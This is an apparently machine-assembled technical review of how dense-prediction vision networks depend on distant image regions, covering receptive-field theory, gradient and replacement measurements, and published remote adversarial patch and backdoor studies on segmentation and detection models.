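# Training vision models to rely less on distant image regions, and what it does for robustness

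## Background: dense predictions, context and receptive fields

In dense prediction, a vision model makes a prediction for every location in an image. The best-known task is semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel a category such as road, person or sky. Other examples are depth estimation, which assigns each pixel a distance, and object detection that looks for objects at every cell of a grid. In most modern systems, the prediction at one location can depend on distant pixels. This usually helps, because an object's surroundings carry information about what it is. It also means that someone who controls one part of a scene may be able to change the model's predictions in another. One response is to change the loss or the training images so that each prediction depends mainly on nearby pixels.

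### Many predictions from one pass

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, then more filters over the result, layer after layer. Networks that classify whole images end with layers that merge everything into a single list of scores. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) pointed out in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* that those last layers are convolutions with very large filters. Rewritten in that form, a classifier accepts an image of any size and returns a grid of scores, which further layers enlarge to the resolution of the image.

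The converted network is faster because neighbouring outputs depend on almost the same pixels, so it computes the shared part once. AlexNet, an early image classifier, took 1.2 milliseconds to score one 227 × 227 image, and the converted version took 22 milliseconds to produce a 10 × 10 grid of outputs from a 500 × 500 image. Running the original separately for each of the 100 outputs would have taken 120 milliseconds.

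Training adds up one error term per pixel. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, write the loss as

L(X) = Σⱼ J(yⱼ, f(X)ⱼ)

where X is the image, yⱼ the true label of pixel j, f(X)ⱼ the network's prediction there, and J usually the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability on the true label shrinks. The input to f is the whole of X for every j. Each term scores a label and contains nothing about where in the image the evidence for that label lay. If water in the lower left helps to predict a boat in the upper right, training will tend to make use of it.

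Grid-based detectors do the same with boxes. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) worked with one called YOLO in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. YOLO is a fast detector that divides the image into S × S cells and predicts B boxes at each, for a total of BS². Every box gets an "objectness" score (how likely it is to hold any object), a score for each category, given that it holds one, and offsets that fix its position. The objectness score is multiplied by the category scores to give the box's final score. YOLO computes all of this in one pass over the image. The older detector R-CNN ran the network separately on each candidate region, so pixels outside a region could not affect its label, but R-CNN was much slower and less accurate.

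### How information travels across the image

The theoretical receptive field of an output is the set of input pixels that can affect it. The architecture fixes this set before training. A 3 × 3 convolution has a field 3 pixels wide, and a second one on top widens it to 5, since each of the three values across its width covers 3 pixels. Striding makes the field grow faster. A layer with stride 2 applies its filter at every second position, so one step in its output corresponds to two steps in its input.

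Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a closed form for networks with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here r is the width of the field in pixels, kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and sₗ is that layer's stride. For the first layer the product is empty and equals 1. In a network of three 3 × 3 layers with strides 1, 2 and 1, the first layer adds 2 × 1 = 2 pixels. The second also adds 2, because its own stride affects only the layers after it. The third adds 2 × (1 × 2) = 4. With the initial 1, the total is 9 pixels, compared with 7 if all the strides were 1.

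Strides multiply from layer to layer, so one step between neighbouring cells in a late layer spans many pixels of the image. Araujo and colleagues list a receptive field of 212 pixels for VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier with an accumulated stride of 32. The segmentation network that Long and colleagues built from it then applies a filter seven cells wide, which adds 6 × 32 = 192 pixels and gives the 404 they report. A 404 × 404 field covers about 65 per cent of the area of a 500 × 500 image.

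Dilation widens the receptive field without coarsening the output. It spaces a filter's weights apart without adding more, so a filter of width k with dilation α spans α(k − 1) + 1 positions, and this span replaces k in the receptive field formula. Yu and Koltun (2015), in *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions*, stacked 3 × 3 filters with dilations 1, 2 and 4, so the field grows from 3 to 7 to 15 positions wide.

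Pooling and attention can give each location information from the whole image in one step. *ParseNet* (2015) added global average pooling to a segmentation network. This averages a feature map over all its positions and supplies the average as context for every local prediction. PSPNet, the network in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (2016), pools at several scales. In an attention layer, the new value at each location is a weighted sum of the values at all locations, with weights that the network computes from the image. The network does not have to give nearby locations more weight than distant ones. PSANet and DANet, two segmentation networks common in the literature on attacks, use versions of attention.

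Depth by itself often has the same effect. Araujo and colleagues' table lists receptive fields of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, using the widest path where a network has several aligned paths from input to output. All three are wider than the 416-pixel images used by the detector that Saha and colleagues studied. A field larger than the image excludes very little of the image, but it is only an upper limit on what can influence an output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that the *effective* receptive field, the part that measurably influences an output, fills only a fraction of the full field.

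### Why designers widened the field

In this literature, context means image content outside the object or pixel that the model is labelling. A small window often doesn't show enough to identify what a pixel belongs to. For example, a patch of smooth white could be part of a van, a fridge or a wall. Object size matters too, because a network that has to trace the boundary of a car or a tumour needs access to all the relevant parts of it (Adaloglou, 2020, *Understanding the receptive field of deep convolutional networks*).

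*Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* gives an example in which a first-generation fully convolutional network (FCN) labelled a boat on a river as a car because of its appearance. Cars are seldom found on rivers, so a model that also used the surrounding water could have corrected the mistake. This failure, among others, motivated PSPNet's pooling.

The same habit can cause errors. Long and colleagues show a photograph in which their network labels the lifejackets in a boat as people. They don't say why. Lifejackets look a little like torsos, but the network may also have learned that boats usually have people in them, which could lead to the same error.

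Segmentation papers mostly measure the benefit with mean intersection over union (mIoU, or mean IU in older work). The score for one category is the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, divided by the number of pixels that belong to the category, that the model assigns to it, or both. If a category has 100 pixels and the model finds 80 of them but also assigns it 20 that belong elsewhere, the score is 80 / 120, or 0.67. The mIoU is the mean of these scores over all categories, and many papers print it as a percentage.

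Yu and Koltun ran a controlled test on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs with 20 object categories. They took a segmentation network that scored 69.8 per cent on the validation images and added a module of dilated convolutions with a receptive field 67 cells wide, on a feature map of 64 × 64 cells. The score rose to 71.3 per cent. A larger module with the same receptive field reached 72.1 per cent, but it had many more channels, so the second gain is hardly evidence about context. The extra layers may also account for part of the first gain.

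Comparisons between whole architectures show the same pattern, but less consistently. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Nakka and Salzmann report clean mIoU of 0.66 for an FCN, 0.73 for PSPNet, 0.72 for PSANet and 0.67 for DANet, all with the same ResNet backbone. Pooling or attention raised mIoU over the FCN by seven points in PSPNet, six in PSANet and one in DANet.

*Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016), a longer version of the FCN paper, describes a direct test of how much a trained network relies on the background. The test masks part of the image in PASCAL VOC and measures the effect on mean IU over the object categories.

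| What the network sees | In training | At test | Mean IU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | full image | full image | 84.8 |
| Objects only, at test | full image | background masked | 81.0 |
| Background only, at test | full image | objects masked | 19.8 |
| Background only, throughout | objects masked | objects masked | 37.8 |
| Outlines only, throughout | both masked | both masked | 29.1 |

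Hiding the background lowered the ordinary network's score by 3.8 points, so it relied mostly on the objects' own pixels. The effect of losing the background alone is probably somewhat larger, because masking also reveals each object's outline. In the fourth row, a network that was never given any pixels of the objects it had to label still scored 37.8. Outlines alone yield 29.1, so about nine points seem to come from the surroundings. Context was therefore informative but mostly dispensable for this older network, which is encouraging for efforts to train away the dependence on it. This may not hold for networks with pooling and attention, which were designed to use context more.

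### Patches, small perturbations and where they lie

A localized perturbation is a change confined to one region of an image. It can occur without an attacker, for example through a smear on the lens or a new billboard. When an attacker designs it, the most important properties are how much the pixels may change and where the region lies.

An adversarial patch replaces pixels outright. If x is the image, m a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and z the attacker's pattern, then the model receives

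x ⊙ (1 − m) + z ⊙ m

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The values in z may be anything a pixel can hold. An attacker can print such a pattern and stick it to a wall. A small-amplitude localized perturbation, by contrast, adds a faint pattern δ to the existing pixels, giving x + m ⊙ δ, and a bound ε on the size of m ⊙ δ keeps it hard to see. Nakka and Salzmann mostly study attacks of this bounded kind. The difference matters for defence. Saha and colleagues argue that methods which assume the altered image stays close to the original in pixel values do not suit patches, since a patch can move a few pixels a very long way.

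The simplest attack puts the patch on the object, like a sticker on a stop sign. Its success reveals little about whether the model depends on distant regions, because the patch alters pixels the model should be using. A remote patch does not overlap the pixels or objects whose predictions it is meant to change. Nakka and Salzmann call attacks with remote patches indirect. They define one mask for the pixels the attacker may alter and another for the pixels whose labels should flip, and require that the two not intersect. In Saha and colleagues' main set-up, the patch is a 100 × 100 square near the top-left corner of a 416 × 416 image, under 6 per cent of its area, and they keep only images in which no object of the attacked category touches it. If the detector then stops detecting a pedestrian on the far side of the image, pixels outside the pedestrian must have influenced the prediction.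 Both groups report that such attacks succeed.

Damage to detectors is usually measured with mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its category is right and its box overlaps a true box by enough; Saha and colleagues require an intersection over union of 0.5. Average precision (AP) is calculated for each category from its detections, ranked by confidence. At each rank, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. AP summarises precision over the range of recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over categories. A patch can lower mAP just by producing false detections on top of itself, with no effect at a distance, so Saha and colleagues discard false detections at the patch before they compute mAP.

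### Strict and soft locality

In a strictly local model, each output depends only on a small, fixed region of the input. If two images are identical within the region for location i, the model gives the same output at i for both. An adversarial patch outside that region therefore cannot affect the output at i. The FCN's 404-pixel receptive field is also fixed, but it covers too much of an ordinary photograph for the model to count as strictly local.

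In a softly local model, each output may depend on the whole image but depends mostly on part of it. There is no agreed threshold for "mostly", so soft locality is a matter of degree and researchers have to measure it. An unusual input could also make an output depend strongly on distant regions again.

Designers can limit a model's reliance on distant image regions by training it to use them less or by changing its architecture so that it can't use them. Saha and colleagues considered both approaches for the object detector YOLOv2. They argued that shrinking the filters in later layers to get a smaller receptive field reduces the model's capacity and gives every object the same window, which hurts detection of large objects. A training penalty can instead set the boundary for each object from its bounding box.

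## Measuring how far a prediction depends on the image

Showing that training has made a model more local requires measuring how much its outputs depend on distant pixels. Most papers measure this with gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes slightly. Any software that can train a network can also compute it.

### Impact as a gradient

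Luo and colleagues consider one output unit, y₀₀, at the centre of the output grid. They define the impact of the input pixel at position (i, j) as the partial derivative

∂y₀₀ / ∂xᵢⱼ

The effective receptive field (ERF) contains every pixel whose impact is not negligible. This definition does not specify what counts as negligible, and later papers define it in different ways.

Luo and colleagues measure an ERF by backpropagating a signal that is 1 at the chosen output and 0 at all the others, instead of the error signal from a loss used in ordinary training. One backward pass gives the derivative of that output with respect to every input pixel. In a network with nonlinear layers, the derivative also depends on the image, so most of their results concern averages over many inputs.

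### Why the centre dominates

The derivation begins with a simple network of n convolutional layers with stride 1, filters k pixels wide, equal weights and no nonlinear steps. A square filter with equal weights is the same as a horizontal pass followed by a vertical one, so one dimension is enough for the argument.

In the backward pass, each layer spreads the signal at every position equally over k positions in the layer below. With k = 3, one layer gives the pattern 1, 1, 1 and two layers give 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. Each number is the number of paths from that input pixel to the output.

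Dividing by the total number of paths turns the pattern into a probability distribution. It is the distribution of the sum of n independent random steps, where each step is equally likely to land on any of k neighbouring positions. One step has variance (k² − 1)/12, and the variances of independent steps add up. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows. Its standard deviation is

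σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

The theoretical receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, so it grows linearly with depth, while the ERF grows only with the square root of depth.

For n = 20 and k = 3, σ is √(20 × 8/12), or about 3.7 pixels, inside a theoretical field of 41 pixels. Along one axis, about 95 per cent of the impact comes from the central 15 pixels. A pixel at the edge has only one of the 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) paths to the output. Quadrupling the depth to 80 layers only doubles σ to 7.3 pixels, while the theoretical field widens to 161.

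Real networks start training with random weights, which are positive as often as negative, so the expected gradient is initially zero at every pixel. Luo and colleagues therefore apply the same argument to the gradient's variance, which spreads from layer to layer in the same way and so also approaches a Gaussian shape. In their simulations, the size of the ERF grew as the 0.56 power of depth, close to the predicted 0.5.

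Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a block of layers, make the ERF smaller. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) explain this in *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* by counting paths again. The output of a residual network combines paths of many lengths. The most common go through only half of the blocks, and their ERF is about 1/√2 as wide as that of the longest path.

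The square-root rule is a poor guide to trained networks. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fitted Gaussians to the ERFs of networks trained on ImageNet photographs. In the versions they used, ResNet-152 has a theoretical field more than three times as wide as ResNet-50's (1,451 pixels against 427), but its ERF was slightly smaller, with a fitted σ of about 60 pixels against 64.

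### What training does to the field

Luo and colleagues measured the ERF before and after training. Their segmentation network, a ResNet trained on the CamVid street scenes, had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. Its ERF was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. They also trained an image classifier with a theoretical field 74 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images. Its ERF grew significantly but still didn't fill the image.

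The ERF should grow during training if distant pixels help with the task and the initial network barely uses them, but it doesn't grow in every model. *OCTOPUS* (2026) tracked the ERF of a vision model that scans the image in eight directions. The ERF was diffuse early in training, which left it room to narrow, and by the end it was sharper and more concentrated. The ERF maps follow a single reference position, so they are weaker evidence than an average over positions.

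The effects of architecture and training are hard to separate when comparing trained models. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) compared vision transformers of two sizes before and after training. Their effective receptive fields looked alike before training, and the larger model's was wider only afterwards.

The clearest evidence that training data can determine how much of an image a model's predictions depend on comes from materials science. In *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency*, Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to predict how the grains in a metal grow. They trained the same series of shallow to deep architectures to predict 10, 100 and 1,000 simulation steps ahead. Networks that predicted further ahead had larger effective receptive fields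 (ERFs), as expected, because changes spread further in that time. For each time step, the ERF at first grew with the theoretical receptive field, then levelled off at a limit that depended on the time step. In one network with a 35-pixel theoretical receptive field, the average ERF was only 12.3 pixels across.

This is encouraging for attempts to make a model more local through training. Extra depth gave these networks access to more distant pixels, but they made little use of those pixels when doing so didn't help with the task. However, grain growth follows local physical rules, whereas distant pixels in a street scene carry information about a label.

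### A measuring procedure

For a segmentation network, a measurement that allows comparison between training methods can go as follows.

1. Choose output pixels at many positions, inside objects as well as along their boundaries.
2. At each one, choose a single class score, such as the score of the class that the model predicts, and backpropagate a signal of 1 from that score alone. Use the score before softmax, the step that converts scores into probabilities.
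3. At every input pixel u, take the absolute value of the gradient in each colour channel and add the channels together. Call the result g(u).
4. Divide g(u) by its total over the image, so that every image has equal weight, and average the resulting profiles by distance from the output pixel.
5. Report the share of the gradient that lies outside a stated radius r, and the radius that holds 95 per cent of it.

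The outside share for one output pixel i is

S(r) = Σ g(u) over pixels with |u − i| > r, divided by Σ g(u) over all pixels

and the 95 per cent radius is the smallest r for which S(r) is at most 0.05. In the 20-layer example, the two-dimensional Gaussian gives S(10) of about 2 per cent and a 95 per cent radius of about 9 pixels. The farthest pixels in the theoretical field are 20 pixels away along each axis. For an object detector, it makes more sense to measure distance from the edge of the object's box, since objects differ in size.

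Shares are better than raw gradients for comparing models. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) reports the share of squared gradient within a fixed radius because the scale of the gradients varied by orders of magnitude between its models. Squaring gives more weight to the few most influential pixels, while taking absolute values is more sensitive to a faint influence spread over a wide area. That sensitivity matters because an attacker might exploit many weak connections together.

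The choice of percentage can also change the conclusion. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) used images of 1024 × 1024 pixels to measure how large a central square must be to contain a given percentage of the total contribution.

| Network | Area holding 50% | Area holding 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-31, with filters up to 31 wide | 43.2% | 98.6% |

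At 50 per cent the two ResNets look almost the same, but at 99 per cent the deeper one has a clearly longer tail. These figures aren't directly comparable with S(r), because the procedure in that paper discards negative gradients and takes the logarithm of each pixel's total before computing the shares. The logarithm gives faint contributions more weight.

A network's effective receptive field can also vary between training runs. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020) examined a dense-prediction network that estimates radar images from satellite images. The network's approximate effective receptive fields always fitted within 53 × 53 pixels, but they varied with the sample, the output pixel and the random seed used in training. A comparison of two training methods should therefore use several networks per method, each trained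 with a different seed.

### Errors in the gradient measurement

Averaging signed gradients can completely hide a dependence. For example, if brightening a distant pixel raises a score by 2 units per unit of brightness in half of the images and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the mean gradient is 0, although the pixel affects the score in every image. The mean absolute gradient is 2. Kim and colleagues avoid the cancellation by setting negative values to zero in each image before averaging, but this discards the pixels that lower the output. Those pixels also matter for robustness, because an attacker can use them as well as the pixels that raise it.

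The choice of output can also make the gradient vanish. Softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_C into probabilities

p_c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_C))

*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares effective receptive field (ERF) maps of attention-based segmentation models with the models' vulnerability to patch attacks. Its formula for the maps sums the derivatives of the predicted probabilities over all classes. These probabilities add up to 1 for every image, so the gradient of their sum is zero at every pixel, and the formula, taken literally, would produce blank maps. The maps in the paper do show differences between models, so they were presumably computed from the scores before softmax.

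Even one probability is an awkward choice, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two classes, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99 per cent confident. An average of raw gradients would therefore mostly describe the pixels the model is unsure about. Dividing by the total for each image, as in step 4, removes this bias.

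The gradient of a single score before softmax can be large even for a distant region that has no effect on the label. The label depends on which score is highest, so it doesn't change when a region raises every score by the same amount. Backpropagating the difference between the highest score and the runner-up avoids this problem, and is a useful check when two training methods give similar results on single scores.

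An average can hide exceptions. If 99 images have an outside share of 1 per cent and one has a share of 60 per cent, the mean is about 1.6 per cent, which looks very local. An attacker who can choose the scene will look for the exception, so the average should be reported with a high percentile and the worst case found, both across images and across output pixels within an image.

Such variation is common. In the grain-growth networks, the ERF was compact inside a grain, long and narrow at a boundary, and broader where several grains met. In a related network that also received a temperature map, the ERF expanded in hotter regions, where the grains change faster. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) found a similar pattern in a network that smooths images. The ERF stayed small at strong edges regardless of the smoothing setting, but expanded away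 from edges as the smoothing increased. An average over all of these positions would not describe any of them well.

### Replacing a distant region

Gradients describe the effect of very small pixel changes, but a patch or a new billboard changes pixels by a lot. A complementary test runs the model on an image, replaces one region, runs the model again, and compares the two sets of labels for all the pixels outside that region. It groups these pixels by their distance from the nearest replaced pixel and reports the share of labels that changed in each group. If 20,000 pixels lie between 100 and 150 pixels away and 600 of them change label, the result for that group is 3 per cent.

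The comparison should use the model's original labels rather than the true ones, because a replacement that corrects a mistake at a distant pixel is also evidence of dependence. Recording changes in the scores also helps, since a large change may leave a pixel's label the same, and a tiny one can change the label if the top scores were nearly tied.

The result depends partly on what replaces the hidden region. A flat grey square has sharp edges that rarely occur in photographs, and the model may respond to those edges more than to the loss of the original content. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) fades the hidden area smoothly into its mean brightness to avoid this problem. Content from another photograph is a reasonable alternative for studying natural changes to a scene. Repeating the test with several fills and positions shows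 how much the result depends on each.

The two tests also run in opposite directions, since backpropagation finds the pixels that influence one output and replacement finds the outputs that one region influences. Spingarn and Michaeli (2024), in *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*, used a small-scale version of replacement on networks that remove noise from photographs. They changed the centre pixel slightly and recorded the absolute difference at every output pixel, averaged over a test set. The pixel's influence was largely confined to an area of about 50 × 50 pixels, even though many of the networks used attention. Removing noise is mostly a local task, so a segmentation network with the same components could behave very differently. The change was also small, so the result is weak evidence of how these networks would respond to a patch.

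### Zero gradient, large response

A model can have no gradient at all towards a distant region on natural images and still respond strongly to a patch there. Suppose that a model labels one pixel as road or car by computing

f = near + 5 max(0, far − 10)

and answers road if f is above zero and car otherwise. Here "near" summarises the pixels around the location, and "far" is the strength of some pattern in a distant region. The operation max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of neural networks. Suppose also that "far" never exceeds 8 in a natural image.

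| Input | near | far | Gradient for far | f | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | −3 | 4 | 0 | −3 | car |
| Same image, other natural content far away | −3 | 8 | 0 | −3 | car |
| Same image, adversarial patch far away | −3 | 14 | 5 | 17 | road |

A patch that raises "far" to 14 adds 20 to f and changes the label, but measurements on natural images miss this dependence. The gradient on every natural image is 1 for "near" and 0 for "far", so the measured ERF is perfectly local, even at a high percentile or on the worst image. The replacement test also misses the dependence if it uses natural content, as the second row shows.

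The size of a finite change depends on the gradient along the whole way from one image to the other:

f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + t(x′ − x)) · (x′ − x) dt

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The ERF uses the gradient only at the starting point, t = 0. In the example, "far" rises by 10 units. The gradient is zero for the first six and 5 for the last four, which accounts for the total of 20. A perturbation with a small bound stays close to the starting point, so the gradient there is a better guide to its effect. A patch can take the model far beyond it. The same gap affects methods that use gradients as a training loss, because a penalty on the gradient for "far" would already be zero on every natural image.

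The gradient can also overstate how much f depends on distant regions. If the distant term were 0.01 tanh(100 far), its gradient at far = 0 would be 1, the same as the gradient for "near". But tanh stays between −1 and 1, so no distant patch could change f by more than 0.01 from that point. A large outside share is therefore a reason to test a model with real changes to the image, but it doesn't prove that anyone can exploit it.

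Segmentation networks can learn to behave much like the gating function. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) used a small picture of Hello Kitty as a trigger. They added it to some of the street scenes in the training data, placing it on something other than a car, and changed the labels of all the cars in those scenes to road. The trained networks labelled ordinary images normally, but they labelled cars as road when the trigger appeared elsewhere in the scene. The effect was weaker when the trigger was farther from the cars.

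Lan, Gu and colleagues deliberately built in this dependence, so we can't infer from their result how often ordinary training produces something similar. A model that labels clean images normally can still have a nonzero gradient at the trigger's location, so a gradient map might have given some warning. But a test that replaced the region with ordinary content would probably have missed the trigger. Finding such a response without knowing the trigger requires searching over what the distant region could contain.

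## Testing with attacks and corruptions placed away from the predicted pixels

An adversarial attack automates this search. It starts from an ordinary image, alters the pixels in one region step by step, and checks whether labels elsewhere change. A successful attack proves that the model depends on that region, but an attack may fail because the dependence is weak or because the search was poor.

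### Indirect attacks

The indirect attacks of Nakka and Salzmann use two non-overlapping masks. M equals 1 at the pixels the attacker may change, and F equals 1 at the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. In their main experiment, M covers the static parts of a street scene, such as road and buildings, and F covers dynamic objects such as cars. The attacker tries to give every dynamic pixel the label of the nearest background, so that a car would be labeled as the road or wall behind it.

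The attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

Σ J(tⱼ, f(X + M ⊙ δ)ⱼ) over pixels with Fⱼ = 1, plus Σ J(pⱼ, f(X + M ⊙ δ)ⱼ) over pixels with Fⱼ = 0

Here tⱼ is the label the attacker wants at pixel j, pⱼ is the label the network gave that pixel on the clean image, and J is the cross-entropy. The first sum falls as the dynamic pixels take on their new labels. The second sum penalizes changes to the rest of the label map, including at the altered pixels, so that the result looks like a plausible street. Pixels outside F kept their labels more than 98 per cent of the time.

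Projected gradient descent, the usual method for such problems, computes the gradient of this objective with respect to δ. It then moves each pixel in M a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and cuts back any change that exceeds the bound ε. Nakka and Salzmann explain in the preprint that the second sum can outweigh the first, so the attack ignores any pixel that already has the desired label with a confidence of at least 0.3. The attack runs for at most 100 steps and stops once 90 per cent of the dynamic pixels have changed, so it normally cannot score above 90 per cent.

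The comparison covers five networks on 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles occupy at least 8 per cent of the area. Changes to the static regions, with a bound of 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, changed the predicted labels of 29 per cent of the dynamic pixels in the FCN, 56 per cent in DRNet (a network with dilated convolutions), 79 per cent in DANet and 85 per cent in both PSPNet and PSANet.

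In that test, the attacker could change pixels right next to a car, which any segmentation network should use to find the car's outline. The next test therefore kept the attack at least d pixels away from every dynamic object. The images were 512 × 1024 pixels, and the table gives the percentage of dynamic pixels that the network assigned the attacker's label.

| Network | Source of context | d = 0 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 150 |
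|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | ordinary convolutions | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRNet | dilated convolutions | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | attention | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | pooling | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | attention | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

The FCN's result is encouraging for softly local models because it suggests that a network can be hard to attack from a distance even if its architecture doesn't rule such attacks out. The FCN has a ResNet backbone, so its theoretical receptive field is probably several hundred pixels wide, yet the attack had almost no effect from 50 pixels away.

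The decline with distance is harder to interpret because a wider gap also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change. The bound on the change at each pixel was also very loose, at half of the pixel range. When Nakka and Salzmann limited the total size of the perturbation instead, the attack's success rate at 100 pixels dropped from 60 to 23 per cent for PSPNet but stayed at about 65 per cent for PSANet.

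They conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but their figures seem to fit a slightly different claim better: sensitivity depends on how much a network uses context, and on accuracy only to the extent that it comes from context. DRNet has a lower clean mIoU than the FCN (0.64 against 0.66) but was more vulnerable at every distance where the attack had any effect.

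### Where an attacker should place the changes

A real attacker would want to alter a few small areas rather than every wall and road surface. To find the best ones, Nakka and Salzmann divided the static region into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels and added a penalty on the size of the perturbation in each block:

λ Σₜ ‖Mₜ ⊙ δ‖₂

where Mₜ is the mask for block t and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the norm is not squared, it pushes the perturbation in many blocks all the way to zero instead of making it slightly smaller everywhere. The attack then keeps the blocks with the largest perturbations and optimises again within them.

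When the attack could change only 5 per cent of the static region, it still relabelled 44 per cent of the dynamic pixels in PSANet and 21 per cent in PSPNet and DANet. It relabelled 4.5 per cent in DRNet and 1 per cent in the FCN. On PASCAL VOC, under the same restriction, it relabelled 69 per cent in PSANet and 12 per cent in the FCN.

On PASCAL VOC, the attack on PSANet succeeded on 68 per cent of pixels when it could change a quarter of the region, but on 80 per cent when it could change only a tenth. A larger area can't weaken the best possible attack, since the attacker can leave the extra pixels unchanged. The search over the larger area must have missed a better solution, so some of the other success rates are probably too low as well.

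Nakka and Salzmann also trained a single pattern to work on every image when placed at the centre. They trained it on 100 images and tested it on 400 others, with a bound of 0.3. A pattern covering 2.3 per cent of the image changed the labels of 60 per cent of all pixels in PSANet, 11 per cent in PSPNet and 4 per cent in the FCN. These counts include the pixels under the pattern, so it had little effect on the FCN at a distance. PSPNet's figure rose to 83 per cent when the pattern covered 9 per cent of the image, so testing only the smaller pattern would have greatly understated PSPNet's vulnerability.

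### Remote patches that insert objects

*IPatch* (Mirsky, 2023) uses a remote patch to make a network find something that isn't there, such as pavement in the middle of a road. The attacker chooses a location and a class, then optimises the patch by comparing the network's output with the desired output only in a region around that location. Mirsky trained 37 segmentation networks on CamVid and counted an attack as successful if the network assigned the chosen class to at least 80 per cent of the target region. On images of 360 × 480 pixels, a patch had to be about 60 to 75 pixels wide to fool the main test network on a single image. Nearly all attacks succeeded when the patch was 100 pixels wide, covering about 6 per cent of the image.

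The attack succeeded 93 per cent of the time on average against the most vulnerable models, but Mirsky did not restrict the patch to valid pixel values, so no one could print it and no camera could record it. This is like setting "far" to 14 in the previous section's gated example, where no possible picture can raise it above 10. The experiment shows that a strong signal can travel between regions inside these networks, but not that a valid patch could produce a signal that strong.

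PSPNet was the least vulnerable architecture in this study, but among the most vulnerable in Nakka and Salzmann's. The studies differ in dataset, image size, backbone, attack goal and limits on pixel values, and any of these could explain the different results. A ranking of architectures from one kind of attack may therefore not hold for another.

Mirsky also applied patches made for one network to 36 others. The results section says the patches changed the target region in 11 to 37 per cent of cases, but the introduction gives a maximum of 25.3 per cent. By either figure, most attacks failed on models they were not made for. A patch made for an undefended model will therefore often fail on a retrained one even if the retrained model is just as vulnerable, so its failure does not show that the defence works.

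In preliminary tests, the attack made the object detector YOLOv3 falsely detect a person in the road 85 per cent of the time. It targeted the coarse output grid that detects large objects. Mirsky found the two finer grids significantly harder to influence and suggests that they depend less on the surroundings. Remote attacks on YOLOv3 also worked on a blank image, so the patch did not need existing scene content. Saha and colleagues' corner patch against the earlier YOLOv2 instead suppresses detections.

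*Delving into the Remote Adversarial Patch in Semantic Segmentation* (2021), a workshop paper, tested a remote patch on segmentation models with different receptive field sizes and reports that mIoU fell by 30 to 100 per cent. It also describes a patch printed on the road that removed a vehicle from the predictions at several positions the attacker did not know in advance.

### Physical patches have weaker effects

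A physical patch has to work from many angles and distances and in changing light, so attackers usually optimise it over many random transformations, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues compared patches on Cityscapes images, in a driving simulator and on a real street. They used a random patch of the same size as a control, which separates the effect of the optimised pattern from that of covering part of the scene.

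On Cityscapes, a 300 × 600 patch covers just under 9 per cent of a 1024 × 2048 image. PSPNet scored an mIoU of 0.67 with a random patch of that size and 0.01 with one optimised by EOT. For ICNet, a faster network for real-time use, the scores were 0.60 and 0.38. Patches optimised for a fixed position, without transformations, did more damage than the EOT patches.

In the simulator, the same group placed patches on virtual billboards and tested three real-time networks in three scenes. Patches optimised without transformations lowered mIoU by at most 0.02 compared with a random patch. The strongest method, which used the billboard's exact position relative to the camera, lowered mIoU by 0.13 in two of the nine network-scene combinations and by 0.06 or less in the other seven.

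They tested ICNet on a real street with a printed 1 × 2 metre poster. The poster changed the labels over a significant area, but parts of the image far from it were unaffected. The test used only one poster and one network, and ICNet had seemed the most robust network on Cityscapes. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* and again found that the damage often stayed near the patch. They also found that two patches did more damage than one.

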